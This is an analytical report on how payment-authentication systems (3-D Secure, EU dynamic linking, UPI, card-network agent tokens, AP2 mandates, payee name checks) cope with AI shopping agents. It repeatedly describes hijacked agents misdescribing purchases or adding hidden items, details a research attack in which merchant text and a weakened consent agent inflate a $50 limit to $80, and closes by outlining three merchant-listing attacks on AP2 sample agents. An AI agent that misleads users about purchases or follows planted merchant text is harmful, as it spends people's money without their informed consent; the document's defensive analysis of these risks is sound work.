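3-D Secure (3DS) lets an online shop ask a card's issuer to check that a purchase comes from the cardholder. EMVCo maintains the specification, and the card networks run branded versions such as Visa Secure. The issuer can run its check in its own app on the user's phone. A shopping agent that works in a browser on a laptop or server can't control what that app shows or press its buttons.

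### From the shop's request to the user's phone

The shop uses software called a 3DS server, and the issuer answers with an access control server. The card network passes messages between them. Suppose the agent is paying for the $80 grinder by card:

1. The shop's server sends an authentication request (AReq) with details of the purchase, the customer and the browser.
2. The issuer's server estimates the risk of fraud.
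3. It sends back an authentication response (ARes). If the risk is low, it can authenticate the payment without asking the user anything, and the purchase skips to step 8. This is the "frictionless flow". Otherwise the issuer asks for a challenge.
4. The checkout sends the issuer a challenge request (CReq), and the issuer's reply tells the user to open the bank's app.
5. The user reads the payment in the app and approves it, for instance with a fingerprint.
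6. The issuer's server reports the outcome to the shop's server (RReq), which acknowledges it (RRes).
7. The issuer's server closes the challenge (CRes), and the user returns to the checkout.
8. The shop sends the ordinary payment request with proof of the authentication, and the issuer approves or declines it.

EMVCo explains that the specification doesn't cover step 5 because the issuer defines and controls it. The issuer can also run the challenge with a one-time code or with Secure Payment Confirmation. A code is a poor choice for agent purchases because somebody has to type it into the checkout page. An agent operating the page will ask the user for the code, and a hijacked agent can describe the purchase falsely when it asks.

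The app avoids this problem. Visa requires the page at the checkout to name the merchant and the amount, direct the user to the bank's app and offer a "Complete" button to press afterwards. An agent could press that button early, but doing so does not approve the purchase, and the issuer can continue the challenge until the user has authenticated in the app.

### Purchases that never reach the app

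The issuer decides whether to send a prompt based on signs of card theft, so a user may never see one. IXOPAY's *TokenEx : EMVCo Property Mapping* lists the data in an authentication request under versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the specification. The data can include the browser's internet address, language and screen size, the age of the customer's account with the shop, the number of purchases in the past six months and the date the customer first used the delivery address.

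An agent in the user's own browser sends the issuer much the same data as the user would. If a hijacked agent adds the bean subscription, the issuer receives a $95 order from a familiar laptop to a familiar address and may well let it through without a challenge. An agent that runs on a company's server is more likely to trigger a challenge because the computer is less familiar, whether or not the agent has added the subscription.

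Merchants can influence whether the issuer requires a challenge. According to IXOPAY's *Brand Specific Guidelines*, more valid data in the request makes a challenge less likely. Merchants can also use a field in the request to ask for a challenge or for none. A merchant that recognises an agent could therefore request a challenge for every order the agent places, although the issuer makes the final decision.

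### What the app shows and who supplies it

Each issuer designs its own approval screen. Typically, the screen shows the amount, the merchant's name and the card. The table lists these and other facts that an issuer could display from the request that IXOPAY documents:

| Fact | Where it comes from | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and currency | The merchant's request | A single total |
| Merchant's name | The merchant's request, using a name that its bank or the card network assigned | May differ from the shop name the user knows |
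| Date and time | The merchant's request | None for this purpose |
| Card | The issuer's records | None for this purpose |
| Repeat payments | The merchant's request, if the merchant marks the payment as recurring | An end date and a minimum interval, but no separate recurring amount |
| Goods | No field | The issuer can't list them |

If the shop's ordinary code fills in the request, every displayed field passes the field-provenance test, because no language model can change the fields on the way to the phone. The merchant's name is more reliable here than on a wallet sheet, where a seller may type its own. But a dishonest seller can register a misleading name with its bank, and the screen may show a marketplace's name instead of the actual seller's, as an AP2 mandate can.

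The recurring fields could give some warning about the beans. A shop could state that further charges will follow at least 28 days apart, and the bank's app could display this. The user still wouldn't learn from these fields whether $95 or $15 will recur, and would learn nothing from them if the shop sent the order as a single ordinary payment.

### Approving a purchase hours later

An ordinary challenge is designed for a user who is at the checkout. Under decoupled authentication, the issuer contacts the user separately and reports the result to the merchant when it has one. EMVCo's *Decoupled Authentication* lists a push notification to a banking app, a text message, an email and a phone call as possible methods.

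The merchant must state in its request that it accepts decoupled authentication and how long it will wait. The issuer then confirms that it will use this method. IXOPAY gives the permitted wait as 1 to 10,080 minutes (one week). An issuer can also switch to decoupled authentication when an ordinary challenge fails, or choose it from the start because the purchase seems to come from an untrusted or stolen device.

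This suits agents better than most of 3DS does. EMVCo designed it partly for devices that can't display a challenge, such as voice assistants, and an agent's browser on a remote server has a similar problem. The agent could submit the grinder order at noon, and the user could approve the payment on a phone that evening. Secure Payment Confirmation doesn't yet allow this.

During the delay, the shop has to hold the price and the stock, which few shops will want to do for a week. If the request for $95 arrives hours after the conversation, the user may not remember that the grinder cost $80, and the app doesn't list the goods.

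Even an ordinary switch to the bank's app can go wrong. EMVCo's *EMV 3-D Secure* describes payments that time out and merchants that never learn the user approved. These failures mostly happen when the shop's page and the bank's app are on the same phone. EMVCo has published recommendations for fixing them.

### What Europe's dynamic-linking rule requires

In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) currently requires strong customer authentication when a payer starts an electronic payment, according to the EBA, the EU's banking regulator. This means at least two independent proofs of identity, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) adds dynamic linking for remote payments because they carry a higher risk of fraud. It leaves the choice of technology to the industry.

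Article 5, in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, sets out the rule:

- The payer must be "made aware of the amount of the payment transaction and of the payee".
- The authentication code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- The code that the payment company accepts must correspond to that original amount and payee.
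- Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

The article also requires payment companies to protect the information the payer sees, so a bank can't comply by showing one amount and linking the code to another.

The rule covers only the amount and the payee, so it misses a swap for a different $80 product, as Secure Payment Confirmation does. A user who approves $95 without knowing about the beans, or $80 to a look-alike seller under its registered name, has still received all the information Article 5 requires. Of the four test cases, dynamic linking is designed to stop only the changed cart.

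It also applies only when strong authentication is required. The EU exempts some payments, including certain low-value and low-risk ones, so a user may see no prompt for those. In the United States, no general law requires a shop to use 3DS.

### The Payment Services Regulation

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation (PSR) and a third payment services directive. The Commission proposed them in June 2023, and negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal in November 2025. Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation in May by 50 votes to 2.

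Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, records that the Council adopted its position on the regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. At the start of November, the regulation still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication to become law. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expected that banks would have to comply in the first half of 2028 if the regulation was published by the end of 2026.

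A merchant can charge a stored card without fresh authentication when the merchant initiates the payment, as with a monthly subscription. Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* that an agent's purchase is not such a payment under the Council's text, though it might look like one. A customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment, and the text requires a mandate given to the merchant, whereas the customer's instruction usually goes to the agent. A 3DS request can label an agent's purchase "other payment", but the label only records what the sender calls it.

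If regulators read the text the same way, a grinder bought on request will need strong authentication unless another exemption applies. Agent purchases would then go through the bank's app more often. This is one practitioner's reading of a text that wasn't yet law, so a shop shouldn't build its checkout around it.

The regulation also extends name checks on bank transfers. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a payment company must compare the payee's name with the account number before sending a transfer, and may owe a refund if it doesn't. This would help against a swapped payee when an agent pays by transfer, but the grinder purchase uses a card.

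### Who pays for a purchase that the user approved by mistake

Under card-network rules, the merchant usually loses the money when a thief uses a stolen card number online. If the merchant authenticated the payment through 3DS, the loss generally moves to the issuer, with exceptions that vary by network, region and type of card. This *liability shift* gives merchants a reason to use 3DS and issuers a reason to challenge risky payments.

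The arrangement works well for stolen cards because the issuer is responsible for telling the cardholder from a thief. It works badly for the bean subscription. Suppose the agent described the order as "Coffee grinder with delivery, $95" and the user approved $95 in the bank's app. The user later disputes the charge for the beans:

- If the user reports fraud, the issuer has a record that the real cardholder approved $95 to this shop with a fingerprint. The liability shift doesn't help, because it settles only whether the merchant or the issuer pays for fraud.
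- If the user complains about the goods, the shop can show that it described the beans accurately, received an order for them and delivered them.

The agent's false summary caused the loss, but the agent's maker isn't a party to either kind of dispute. The approval in the bank's app may even hurt the user's case, because it is strong evidence that the user agreed to the total, even though the app never showed what the total was for.

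UK law has a similar gap. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from December 2026, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays routine invoices under £1,000. Hidden text in one invoice gets the agent to send the money to a fraudster's account. The business might claim a refund for an unauthorised payment, but its bank can answer that the business authorised the agent to pay invoices. The business might also turn to the UK's reimbursement scheme for people tricked into sending bank transfers, but the scheme's definition refers to deceiving a consumer, and the rules don't address cases where the fraudster deceives software.

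The business in that example never saw the payment. A user who approves a total in a bank's app has a weaker claim that the payment was unauthorised, even though approving it gave the user no better understanding of the purchase. Wagman (2026) makes the general point that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge" in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a discussion at a US banking conference about how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated when the bank may see only what the agent spent. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability.

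### Whether the bank should receive the cart

If the bank's app listed the goods, the cardholder would see the hidden item on a device that the agent doesn't control. The list would also give the issuer better evidence in a dispute. 3DS messages allow extensions for data that the main specification leaves out, and EMVCo's white paper already covers one for the travel industry. Adding the cart's contents seems technically possible, but merchants, card networks and issuers would all have to support it.

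The main objection to giving banks details of what was bought is privacy. Purchases can reveal a pregnancy, an illness, a religion or a political cause, and a bank could use the details in lending or marketing, or lose them in a breach. AP2 keeps details of the goods out of its payment mandate for this reason. Merchants may also object for commercial reasons, since banks and card networks would learn a lot about their business from a record of every basket.

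The bank's app could show some details of an order without naming the products. 3DS requests can already include the number and value of gift cards in an order and whether the customer has bought the goods before. Similar fields could report the number of products and any monthly charge, so the app could show "2 products, $95 today, then $15 a month". This would reveal the bean subscription, but not that an agent had swapped one product for another at the same price.

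A more complete design would have the merchant encrypt its signed order for the app on the user's phone. The bank's servers would forward the order without being able to read it. The app would compare the order's hash with the one in AP2's payment mandate and show the user every item. But the bank also writes the app, so the user would have to trust the bank not to have the app send the list of items back to its servers.

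I would start with the count and the monthly charge, because they need little new data and address a common kind of deception.

EMVCo announced in November 2025 that it was considering how 3DS could support agent payments. Manahan (2026) reports that a task force is now studying consumer intent and "privacy-preserving interaction models".

### India's shared PIN page

Each issuer in the 3DS system designs its own approval screen, whereas India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money directly between bank accounts, shows every user the same PIN page, even though they pay through apps from many companies. The developer Rithvik Vibhu explains that the page comes from the Common Library, compiled software that the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) distributes to certified banks and their partners.

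The library also encrypts the PIN. According to an unofficial *CL specification*, the library joins the amount, the payer, the payee, a reference number and identifiers for the app, phone number and device into one string. This resembles dynamic linking. If the receiving system checks the string, nobody can reuse an approval for a larger amount or a different payee.

A shared page helps with agent purchases because the shopping app's maker doesn't design it and users see the same page wherever they pay. But the payment app still supplies the amount and the payee, and the string doesn't list the goods. UPI therefore does more to protect the PIN and the link to the payment than to show users what they are buying.

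The PIN page has a smaller role in UPI's agent pilots. In October 2025, NPCI, OpenAI and the Indian payments company Razorpay announced a pilot for buying through ChatGPT, with the online grocer BigBasket and the telecoms company Vi among the first merchants. The pilot used UPI Reserve Pay, which lets a user set money aside for a merchant to collect in several payments. The user enters the PIN when reserving the money, before the agent has filled a cart, so the PIN page can't show the total of any order.

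### The grinder in the bank's app and on the PIN page

The table assumes that the issuer sends a challenge and that the UPI user enters a PIN for this purchase. If the issuer lets the payment through without a challenge, the user sees nothing in the bank's app in any of the four cases.

| Test case | Bank's app | UPI PIN page |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden item | Shows $95 but no goods; could show that charges recur if the merchant reports it | Shows the higher total but no goods |
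| Swapped payee | Missed if the seller registered a convincing name | Missed if the payee has a convincing name |
| Changed cart | A $120 charge fails if the issuer compares it with the approved amount | A higher charge fails if the receiving system compares the amounts |
| Steered choice | Shows $120 | Shows the higher price |

The bank's app works best against the changed cart, because the issuer both records the approved amount and decides on the charge. A dishonest shop can skip AP2's hash comparison but not the issuer's check. The app does worse against the hidden item than a plain chat panel that copies the merchant's line items, although the app is much harder for an agent to tamper with.

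## Card-network agent programmes and approval given in advance

The bank's app and the other surfaces described so far ask the user about one particular payment. But a user may want the agent to buy something when they aren't there to confirm it, for example "Get this grinder when it's back in stock, for no more than $80." The user then approves limits in advance, and no screen shows the order before the agent pays. The card networks and AP2 have each built ways to record such an approval and check later charges against it.

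### From a card to an agent's token

Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay both give the agent a token to use instead of the card number. Open Bank Project, a banking-software vendor, dates Agent Pay to April 2025 and reports that Mastercard is working with Microsoft and IBM on trials of its "Agentic Tokens". American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* gives the example of a small business owner whose agent buys a web domain and pays for hosting within a budget.

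In outline, the grinder purchase takes five steps:

1. The user adds a card in the agent's app, and the issuer may check that the card is the user's.
2. The user creates a passkey for approving the agent's payments.
3. The card network issues a token that only this agent can use.
4. The user states what to buy and within what limits, and approves this instruction with the passkey.
5. The agent finds the grinder and asks to pay. The network compares the charge with the recorded instruction.

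The screens come from different companies, and most of them show no purchase:

| Step | Who draws the screen | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the card | The agent's maker, and the issuer if it runs a check | The card |
| Creating the passkey | The phone, computer or browser | A passkey prompt |
| Issuing the token | Nobody | Nothing |
| Approving the instruction | The agent's maker, with a passkey prompt from the device | A finished cart if the agent already has one, otherwise only rules |
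| Matching the charge | Nobody, unless the charge fails | Nothing |

The user's only view of the purchase is therefore usually on a screen from the agent's maker. An ordinary passkey prompt doesn't show a price, so if the model fills in the instruction screen, a hijacked agent could display an $80 limit and record a $120 one. Under the field-provenance test, which also applies to chat panels, every limit on the screen should come from the record that the network will later use.

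The network can check a purchase against the user's advance approval using only the data it receives. A card payment normally carries an amount and a merchant's name, so the network can enforce limits such as "no more than $80" or "only this shop", but it can't tell whether the agent bought a coffee grinder or an $80 toaster. The agent could also send a description of the goods, but a hijacked agent could falsify it.

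Other parts of the networks' programmes identify the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol secures communication between agents and merchants during a purchase, according to FStech's *Banks, bots and buying*. Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. Such checks can keep out an impostor but do little about prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still has its own identity and token.

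### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is a format for proving what the user allowed. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes three elements of the record. It links the user to a cryptographic key, often one that the user's device protects. It states the limits and what the user has delegated to the agent. It also lets each company see only the part it needs, so a merchant and an issuer can check the same approval without seeing the same details.

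Verifiable Intent has joined AP2 at the FIDO Alliance. According to Kaushik, AP2 standardises how companies define and communicate the user's consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how they represent that consent as evidence. Verifiable Intent also works without AP2. An issuer that receives the record can check it directly, without relying on the agent company's private logs.

This makes it easier for a bank to decide whether the agent had permission to spend $80. Kaushik goes further and describes the record as evidence of what the user "actually approved". As with AP2's signatures, that is true only if the screen showed the limits accurately.

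### Budgets that span several purchases

A signed record stays the same as the agent spends, so it can't show how much of a budget is left. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Suppose the first three orders come to $270 and the agent places a fourth for $50. The token is valid, the merchant has done nothing wrong and $50 is well below $300. Only a company that knows about the earlier orders can see that the total has reached $320.

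On 1 September 2026, EMVCo released a draft framework that proposes shared "Intent Services" for this problem. Companies involved in a payment could use them to register, refer to, retrieve and manage a user's instruction before, during and after a purchase. A service could also record whether the instruction was still active, so a user who cancelled the grocery budget would not depend on every merchant being told.

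A running total has to account for simultaneous purchases. With $270 spent, two shops could each check a $30 order and be told that it fits, and the agent would end up spending $330. To prevent this, the service would have to reserve the first $30 before answering the second shop. Aviv and colleagues include this kind of reuse in their catalogue of AP2 threats. They score reuse of a mandate at 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 when several agents can use the same approval at once, both in the medium band.

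The drawback is another store of personal information. A standing instruction can reveal what someone plans to buy, which AP2 is designed to keep from the payment side. The draft lets authorised parties retrieve this information, so its effect on privacy will depend on who is authorised and which fields they can retrieve.

The comment period closed on 30 September, and the draft does not require anyone to adopt the services. EMVCo says the framework will help identify changes to its other specifications, including 3-D Secure. It may also add a marker to show that an agent took part in a transaction. Even without a shared record of intent, an issuer could use that marker to decide when to send a prompt to the bank's app.

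### Open mandates in AP2

AP2 handles a purchase in the user's absence with open mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished cart. For the grinder, the limits might be one coffee grinder, a maximum of $80 and one permitted payee. Aviv and colleagues set out the sequence:

1. The agent assembles an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, and the trusted surface shows them to the user.
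2. If the user approves, the signed mandates include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
3. The user leaves. The agent later fills a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that cart and signs them with its own private key.
5. The wallet checks the payment against the limits in the open payment mandate, and the merchant checks the order against those in the open checkout mandate.

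When the user gives approval in advance, the agent holds a key that can sign for purchases, which it doesn't have when the user is present. A hijacked agent can therefore sign for any cart that fits the limits. It can't raise the limits, because the earlier signature covers them. If it tries to pay $120 on an $80 mandate, the wallet should refuse.

The wallet and the merchant enforce the limits recorded in the mandate but can't check whether the user wanted them. Aviv and colleagues warn that an agent may fill in a missing limit itself when it should have asked the user. For example, if the user never mentioned a shop, the agent might leave the payee unrestricted. The signatures would then protect a much broader permission than the user intended.

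### How a $50 camera became an $80 approval

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a request for one camera at no more than $50. The shopping agent in their testbed consists of several specialised agents, including a consent agent that compares the proposed limits with the user's request. Its original instructions require it to flag any limit that exceeds what the user asked for and any missing restriction.

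The attack needs three things to go wrong:

- *The consent agent becomes lenient.* An update changes its instructions and nothing else. It now accepts a departure from the user's request if the surrounding information seems to justify it.
- *The merchant supplies a justification.* Its catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "authorization headroom", and that the payee will become clear at checkout.
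- *A price tool turns the claim into limits.* The merchant's tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent's software converts the range into a maximum of 8,000 cents. Because the tool named no payee, the software adds no payee restriction.

The consent agent reads the merchant's terms, finds the changes reasonable and gives no warning. The trusted surface then presents the mandates. The screen describes the task as buying a single camera at an expected price of $50. It also shows the $80 maximum and the lack of any payee limit, but presents them as headroom for the checkout. The user accepts the merchant's explanation and approves.

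Later, the merchant creates a checkout for the same camera at $80, and the agent signs the closed mandates. The user pays 60 percent more than the original limit, even though every signature is valid and the price is within the approved range.

The trusted surface accurately showed what the user was signing, including the $80 figure, but an accompanying explanation made that figure look like a technicality. A faithful display would have fixed the problem if the screen had shown only a $50 purchase while the user signed for $80, but it could not fix a misleading explanation. The missing payee restriction did no damage in this case, because the camera's real seller collected the money, but it would also have let the agent pay a look-alike shop.

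The demonstration shows that the software will carry a merchant's excuse into a valid mandate. It doesn't show how often people would accept the excuse, because the researchers wrote the user's approval into the scenario and tested no real shoppers. The attack is also hard to set up, because the attacker needs influence over the catalogue, control of a tool, and a consent agent whose instructions have already drifted or that the attacker can change. A merchant would normally have the first and often the second. The third is less likely, though an agent company could accidentally weaken its own instructions while trying to reduce unnecessary warnings.

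### Showing limits so that people can refuse them

Aviv and colleagues propose rules for the trusted surface:

- Show the exact maximum, not a general price range.
- State openly when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee.
- Reject a maximum above the user's limit, or a missing payee restriction, unless the user explicitly authorised it.
- Sign only what the surface displayed.

For the camera purchase, the screen might read "This agent can spend up to $80. It can pay any seller." That is harder to misread than "about $50, plus checkout headroom". Stating that the agent can pay any seller matters because people don't easily notice a missing restriction, and a blank payee field looks like a detail that somebody will fill in later.

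Rejecting a limit that is too high is the strongest of these rules, since it works even if the user isn't paying attention. But the trusted surface needs the user's $50 maximum for comparison. If the shopping agent supplies that figure, a hijacked agent can report $80 instead, and an $80 limit will pass the check. The simplest solution would be for the user to enter or choose the maximum on the trusted surface before the agent starts shopping. This is a small extra task, done once for a permission that may cover many purchases.

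The remaining fixes apply before the mandate reaches the screen. The software may take a price or a fee from a merchant's text, but it should never raise a ceiling or remove a restriction because of that text. Ordinary code outside the model should decide when to alert the user, and the company should record and approve every change to an agent's instructions as it would a change to its code. With these fixes, the user would still have received a warning even if the consent agent in the demonstration had accepted everything in the merchant's text.

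### When the purchase should come back to the user

An open mandate can do better than a confirmation screen in one respect. The table compares narrow limits for the grinder with the kind of broad permission that the camera's merchant obtained:

| Test case | Up to $80, known shop only | Up to $120, any seller |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden item | The $95 total fails; a free first bag of beans could pass unless the limits exclude subscriptions | Passes |
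| Swapped payee | Fails if the wallet checks a verified identity and not only a name | Passes |
| Changed cart | A $120 cart fails | Passes |
| Steered choice | The $120 grinder fails, but a poor $80 one passes | Passes |

None of the earlier surfaces stops the steered choice, because each shows the $120 price truthfully and the user accepts it. A fixed ceiling stops it because the user set the figure before the agent read any shop's claims. The ceiling also blocks some honest purchases, such as when delivery brings the grinder to $84.

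A purchase should return to the user as a finished cart on a trusted surface, with the reason for the interruption, if the total exceeds the ceiling, the payee isn't on the list, the order contains a recurring charge that the mandate didn't cover, or the budget has run out. The same applies when software can't decide whether a limit such as "a quiet grinder" holds. Ordinary code can't check that limit, and a planted review may sway a model's opinion. AP2 has an error for unresolved constraints, and when it occurs, asking the user is safer than letting the agent choose an interpretation.

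Asking every time would defeat the purpose of approval in advance, and for some uses it is impossible. American Banker reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines is meant for agents that make very large numbers of very small purchases from each other. For ordinary shopping, the networks expect people to give agents more permission as they gain experience with them. Visa argues that people will need reliable purchases with a human in the loop before they accept full autonomy. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) reports a similar view from Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez.

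Experience is a good guide to whether an agent understands someone's taste in coffee, but 50 successful orders from honest shops don't test whether it will resist an attack. A sensible system could let the agent choose more freely as its record improves, but keep the spending limit and the list of payees as the user set them.

PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that 52 percent of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent reaches the checkout on a $300 purchase. Making that choice would at least bring them back before the payment goes through, though they could choose a card without checking the cart.

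### The banks' warning and the record they want

On 22 September 2026, six banks published principles for agent purchases: NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters report, says the banks found customers enthusiastic but thought the technology was moving faster than standards and consumer protection. Customers worried that an agent would buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to fraud, and they didn't know who would help them if that happened.

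The banks singled out agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, and agents that steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. They plan to ask policymakers to require disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction, more openness about how agents make decisions, and safeguards for customers' data. Banks earn money from card payments, so they have a commercial reason to criticise the alternatives. Their point about protection is still valid, because a user who pays by a method without chargebacks may have no way to recover the $15 for the beans.

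Visa and Mastercard already had products on the market. Adams reported their new tools for managing agent risk five days before the banks' warning. A month earlier, the two networks had joined the stablecoin company Rain and about two dozen firms to standardise authorisation, Adams (2026) reports in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that payment companies were pressing ahead as the banks called for standards. The consultant Richard Crone complained to American Banker that "Visa is enabling the LLM before they're enabling their banks and the retailers."

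Some banks have since imposed their own restrictions on agents. In October, PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that four of the largest US banks were refusing access to agents that log in with a customer's details. In November, JPMorgan Chase began blocking agents from shopping with credit cards that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS. Such a block gives agent companies a reason to use the networks' tokens, which an issuer can recognise and cancel without replacing the customer's card.

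PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the six banks also want an auditable record that starts with what the customer asked the agent to do. Fortune (2026) describes a US bill from July that would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions. The bill would also direct the standards agency NIST to find or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. But it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved, from the user's request to the final outcome.

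Such a chain would help the user who approved $95 in a bank's app without knowing about the beans. It could show that the user asked for a grinder and that the agent added a subscription, which neither the bank's record nor the shop's order reveals. This works only if ordinary software saves the user's own words before the model acts on them, because a hijacked agent that writes the record of the request can add the beans there too.

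## What the merchant's own words can and cannot establish

Saving the user's own words protects the record of what the user asked for, but the product's name, price and stock status usually come from the merchant, and often the seller's name does too.

A field on a confirmation screen can have three separate properties: it came from this merchant, nobody altered it on the way, and it is true. A merchant-signed checkout establishes the origin and the lack of alteration, but not the truth. How much that matters depends on the field:

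| Field | What makes it true | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "$80" | The merchant's decision to sell at that price | Whoever compares the charge with the approved amount |
| "Steel burrs" | The grinder itself | The user, after delivery |
| "The $80 model is discontinued" | The manufacturer's decision | The manufacturer or another shop |
| "Sold by Corner Coffee" | Who runs the shop and receives the money | A bank, a company register or a marketplace |

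The price is the safest of these, because the merchant sets it and only has to keep to it.

The claim that the $80 model is discontinued may not appear in the signed order. Aviv and colleagues point out that AP2's signatures don't cover the catalogue text that influences what goes into a cart.

### The name on the charge

The merchant descriptor is the business name and related text that a merchant supplies for payment screens and card statements. A business normally sets it up with its acquirer, the bank or processor that accepts card payments on its behalf. The acquirer checks who owns the business and where to send its money, and records a name for its charges. The text is often limited to about 25 characters, so long names are cut off. Many processors let the merchant change part of the text for each sale, for example to add an order number.

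These checks can establish that a real business is behind the account, but not that it is the shop the user had in mind. Suppose the grinder shop trades as Corner Coffee and belongs to a company called Hillside Retail Ltd. Both names are legitimate, but a user who sees only "Hillside Retail" may think the charge is fraudulent. A look-alike seller could register Brightway Ltd and trade as "Corner Coffee Co". Both shops would then look familiar by trading name, but the user would recognise neither by legal name alone. Showing both names beside the web domain gives the user more to compare, especially if the wallet also shows whether the user has paid this business before.

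A marketplace often takes the card payment in its own name and pays the seller later, so the bank's screen shows the marketplace's name instead of the seller's, and an AP2 mandate can do the same. An agent could switch from a well-reviewed seller to a fraudulent one without changing any payment details, although the marketplace may still refund the user.

The marketplace has the missing information about the seller. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires marketplaces to collect traders' identity details and try to verify them before letting the traders sell to consumers. A confirmation screen could therefore take the seller's name from those records instead of the listing, and read "Sold by Brightway Ltd, payment to the marketplace".

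### Matching a name to a bank account

For bank transfers, someone other than the seller can check the payee's name. The UK's service is called Confirmation of Payee and the EU's is Verification of Payee. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes the EU procedure. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which replies with a match, a close match, no match or a notice that it can't check. After a close match, the payer sees the account holder's real name.

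The two services cover different payments:

- *UK.* The check applies to Faster Payments, the country's instant transfers, and to CHAPS, its high-value system. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021), it runs when a customer adds a payee or changes a payee's account details. More than 320 organisations now offer it, covering over 99 percent of Faster Payments, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*.
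- *EU.* The check applies to ordinary and instant transfers in euros. The European Payments Council, which runs the scheme, counted 2,768 participating payment companies in April 2026, all but 25 of them in the euro area (EPC (2026)). Polish banks have until July 2027, according to KIR's *Poles see VoP as additional protection against transfer errors and fraud* (2026).

Neither service covers card payments.

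The best estimate of the effect on fraud is in the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022). The regulator looked only at the four of eight scam types that a name check might prevent, which made up about half of losses in 2021. It compared payment companies that had introduced the check with those that hadn't, starting from the third quarter of 2020:

| Compared with | Value of these scams | Number of these scams |
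|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | Down 10% | Down 35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | Down 17% | Down 43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | Down 16% | Down 21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | No discernible impact | No discernible impact |

Even the early falls may overstate how much fraud the check prevented. The regulator had found scams moving to companies without the check, which exaggerates the difference between companies that had it and those that didn't. Criminals also used accounts that returned a match, or persuaded victims to ignore a mismatch, for instance by saying that the account was too new to match. The effect on honest mistakes is clearer, because people who mistype an account number aren't trying to get around the check. The value of misdirected payments fell by 35 percent in the first full year.

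Early EU figures on Verification of Payee mostly describe its use. Worldline's *Verification of Payee is now live in the Eurozone* reports 61 percent full matches, 25 percent close matches and 14 percent mismatches at launch. Many of the mismatches were presumably honest payments to a business under its trading name. PKO BP's *Safer euro payments* (2026) treats a missing "GmbH" or similar legal ending as a close match, but a trading name such as "Corner Coffee" may share no words with a legal name such as "Hillside Retail Ltd". In a Latvian survey, 68 percent of people had noticed the check, and half of those said it had helped prevent an incorrect transfer (Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*). 15min's *Lietuvos bankas tyrė, ar pokyčiai užkirto kelią sukčiams* reports that financial firms surveyed by Lithuania's central bank saw less fraud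 through fake advertisements, but that scammers had adapted.

When an agent pays by transfer, the value of the bank's name check depends on where the expected name comes from. Suppose a fake page supplies an account number belonging to Brightway Ltd. If the user supplies the name "Hillside Retail Ltd" from an old receipt, the bank will report a mismatch. If the agent copies both the name and the number from the fake page, the bank will report a match, because Brightway Ltd owns the account. KIR notes that a warning doesn't block the transfer and that the person making it decides whether to proceed. An agent shouldn't be able to make that decision, so a mismatch should stop the agent and send the decision to the user.

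### What merchant text did to AP2's sample agents

Name checks can't test a claim about a product. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (September 2026), Louck, Dvir and Stulman measured how much a merchant can achieve through its listings alone. They ran AP2's unmodified sample software, version 0.2.0, with an honest user, shopping agent and wallet. The wallet held accounts for 51 fictional customers. The malicious merchant was a genuine participant that could write anything in its product text.

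They tested three kinds of attack:

- *Vault Whisper* gets the agent to ask the wallet for another customer's saved payment methods.
- *Branded Whisper* corrupts the cart, for instance with an extra item, a higher price or a different payee.
- *Selection Whisper* makes a false statement about stock or about which product has replaced which. The agent then recommends a dearer product that really is on sale at the displayed price.

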